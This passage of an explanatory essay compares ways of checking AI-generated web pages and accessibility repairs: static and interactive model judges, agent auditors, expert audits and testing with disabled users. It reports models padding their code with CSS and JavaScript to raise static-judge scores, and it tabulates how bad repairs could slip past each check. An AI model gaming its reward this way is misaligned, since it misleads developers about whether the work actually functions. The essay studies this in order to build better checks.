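On 671 tasks, the static judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.905 depending on which model acted as judge. Yet it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, though ties may partly explain this. Errors in individual comparisons can cancel out in a ranking based on hundreds of pages, but not when a repair tool is used to accept or reject a single change to one page.

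Training also exposed a way to game static judges. The models wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript, which raised their scores. A judge that reads code can give credit for a feature that doesn't work, so the Qwen Team built an interactive judge with three stages:

1. A planner receives the task and a description of the page, including its controls and the keys it responds to. It writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
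2. A program carries out the list in a real browser, recording the screen and any changes to the page.
3. A judge model scores the page using frames from the recording, the source code and the checklist.

With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher than with either static judge. The Qwen Team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four attempts at each page, then trained a model on the chosen pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545, but ratings on that benchmark could differ by up to 30 points between repeated runs, so the human result is more convincing. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the judge operating the pages, because there was no second model trained on a static judge's choices.

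The interactive judge has limits too. Its planner writes the whole list of actions before any of them runs, which keeps costs down and prevents one mistake from leading to another. But if a click opens an unexpected dialog, the judge can't explore it. The final scoring still uses the source code, so padding might still have some effect. A screen recording also doesn't include what a screen reader announces, so Jahangir and Ishii's webcam page, which flooded users with spoken instructions, could look fine in one.

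An agent that picks each action after seeing the last result can explore more freely, but it makes other mistakes. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with human experts on 654 pairs of web pages. The best model agreed with the experts' preferences on 70% of the pairs, a person on 85%, and an agent that operated the pages on 61%. In checks of whether a page could do a particular task, judges that read the code tended to accept features that didn't work, while agents tended to reject working features because they failed to operate them. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

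People also needed help with these comparisons. Two experts agreed on only 65% of a sample of page pairs, but on 91% when ties were left out, so they mostly disagreed about whether either page was better. With a detailed list of criteria, agreement rose to 92% even with ties included.

Developers can also use interactive tests to correct a model that judges interfaces without operating them. In *When Interfaces Speak*, a judge that read the code and a text outline of the controls could give high scores to interfaces with broken controls. The researchers had a simulated user operate a sample of the interfaces, then checked whether each task had ended with the right entry in a database. Another model compared these outcomes with the judge's scores and revised the scoring rules. This takes far fewer interactive tests than testing every interface. But the simulated user received each interface's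 source code, so it may have coped with controls that would confuse a person.

### Agents that try the keyboard

*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of agents to find accessibility faults, a task none of those judges was built for. Each agent is responsible for one WCAG criterion and can press keys, resize the page, measure contrast and take screenshots before it reaches a verdict.

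The researchers compared the agents with expert audits of 24 pages from scholarly websites. They used 250 page-criterion pairs, and the experts had reported a fault in 78 of them.

| Method | Reported faults found | Share of its findings that matched the experts' | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe-core | 36% | 90% | None |
| Model given a screenshot and an outline of the page | 67% | 61% | $6.38 |
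| Agents operating the page | 86% | 56% | About $64 |

The agents' cost comes from a later run with nearly the same accuracy. Their biggest advantage was on keyboard faults, where they found nine out of ten and the other two methods found none. One such fault is a keyboard trap, a control that a keyboard user can enter but not leave, and the obvious way to find one is to press the keys. Operating the page helped less with other faults. The agents found three of the five contrast failures, while the model with the screenshot found four.

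More than 56% of the agents' findings may be correct, because the expert reports didn't list every fault. Mishra and colleagues marked 27 of the agents' 53 unmatched findings as possibly real. No independent expert has checked those 27, but if all of them are real, 78% of the agents' findings would be correct. The costs exclude the time a person would need to review the findings.

The study didn't test repairs. In a loop like Wanscher and colleagues', these agents could catch a change that creates a keyboard trap, but two runs with the same model on the same pages disagreed on 9 of the 250 verdicts. A loop that keeps a change whenever the next audit finds fewer faults would sometimes keep a useless change because that audit missed a fault. Running each audit several times would reduce this problem but cost more.

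### What testing with disabled people adds

People with disabilities can show whether a repaired page lets them do what they came to do. W3C's *Involving Users in Evaluating Web Accessibility* recommends fixing the obvious barriers first, so that test sessions can focus on less predictable problems. A session can be as simple as a developer asking someone who uses a screen reader to find a figure in a draft table, and watching what happens. According to W3C, informal tests like this throughout a project work better than a single formal test at the end.

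Watching someone struggle with an interface doesn't always reveal the cause. If a person can't operate a menu by keyboard, the fault could be in the page, the browser or the assistive technology, or the person may not know the right keys. An expert usually has to work out which, and then check that a proposed fix won't create problems for other users.

The payments to participants are modest. *From Struggle to Success* (2026), a study of computer assistance for blind people, paid 12 screen reader users $30 each, or $360 in total. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) paid 16 people $70 each, or $1,120. These totals exclude the time spent finding participants and running the sessions. Recruitment can be harder than covering the payments. Wanscher and colleagues tried to include users from the groups their tool was meant for but couldn't recruit them in time.

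Small groups can also miss serious problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen participants runs into it is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one participant encounters it is 27% with three participants and 79% with 15. Even if none of the 15 has serious trouble, up to about 18% of similar users could (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Participants are also rarely a random sample. W3C warns against assuming that one disabled person's experience applies to others, including people with the same disability.

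Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which effectiveness, speed and satisfaction were only weakly related. People may like a repaired page without finishing their tasks any more often, so it's best to choose the main measure before the test.

Accessibility experts are easier to recruit than a varied group of users, but they often disagree with one another. *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* compared 22 experts with 27 less experienced evaluators. For about half of the WCAG criteria, the experts failed to reach 80% agreement on whether a page passed. They also missed about a third of the true problems. The less experienced group missed 49%, and 42% of the problems they reported weren't real. In *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?*, a blog post about a follow-up study, the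 researchers report that evaluators reach about 70% agreement and suggest that discussing the results together might raise it, though nobody had tested that.

Simulated users would be cheaper than either group, but a model that plays a disabled person may repeat stereotypes, and designers may mistake its answers for real experience. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) presents a tool that simulates how people with different cognitive needs might use an interface. The paper limits the tool to helping designers examine their own assumptions and explicitly rules out "surrogate participation".

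### Which check for which decision

*The Verification Horizon* argues that every current way of checking an agent's work has a weakness. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but cover little of what people want. Model judges are cheap and cover more, but a model in training can learn to exploit them. Human experts do well on both coverage and resistance to gaming but cost too much to use at scale. For interfaces, this assessment slightly overrates rule-based tests, which Matuzović got past with one line of CSS, and experts, who miss many problems.

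| Check | What it can cover | Approximate cost | How a bad repair could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Faults with an exact definition, such as low contrast | Almost nothing | Hide the faulty element |
| A model that reads the page | Meaning and appearance | $0.27 per page | Add code or text that looks right but doesn't work |
| A model that operates the page | Keyboard use, forms and other behaviour | $2.70 per page | Work only for the actions the model tries |
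| Disabled people | Whether they can complete real tasks | $30 to $70 per person, plus staff time | Suit only these participants or these tasks |

The costs per page come from Mishra and colleagues' test, which covered about ten criteria on each page.

Rule-based checks are fast enough to run after every edit, and a functional test can run with them, since accessibility fixes sometimes break features. A model that operates the page is better suited to checking changes in menus, dialogs and forms. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark for generated websites, combines scripted tests with an agent in a browser because scripts miss visual quality and the agent can't efficiently check complicated internal states.

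Testing with disabled people makes the most sense where a mistake would affect many pages or stop someone from finishing an important task. A new checkout or a template shared by a thousand pages justifies the expense, but a single missing label usually doesn't. User testing can also settle cases where automated checks disagree, or where a repair changes the order of a page and no rule defines the best order. A team should have evidence from people who will depend on a repair tool's changes before it lets the tool publish them without approval.

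A team can get some of that evidence by asking participants to try a random sample of the repairs its tool has accepted. If 10 of 50 are useless or harmful, the rate among all accepted repairs is probably between 10% and 34%. The failures would also help the team improve its rules, much as the database outcomes did in *When Interfaces Speak*. The team would then need new participants and new tasks to test the improved tool, for the same reason that researchers keep held-out tests away from a program-repair tool.
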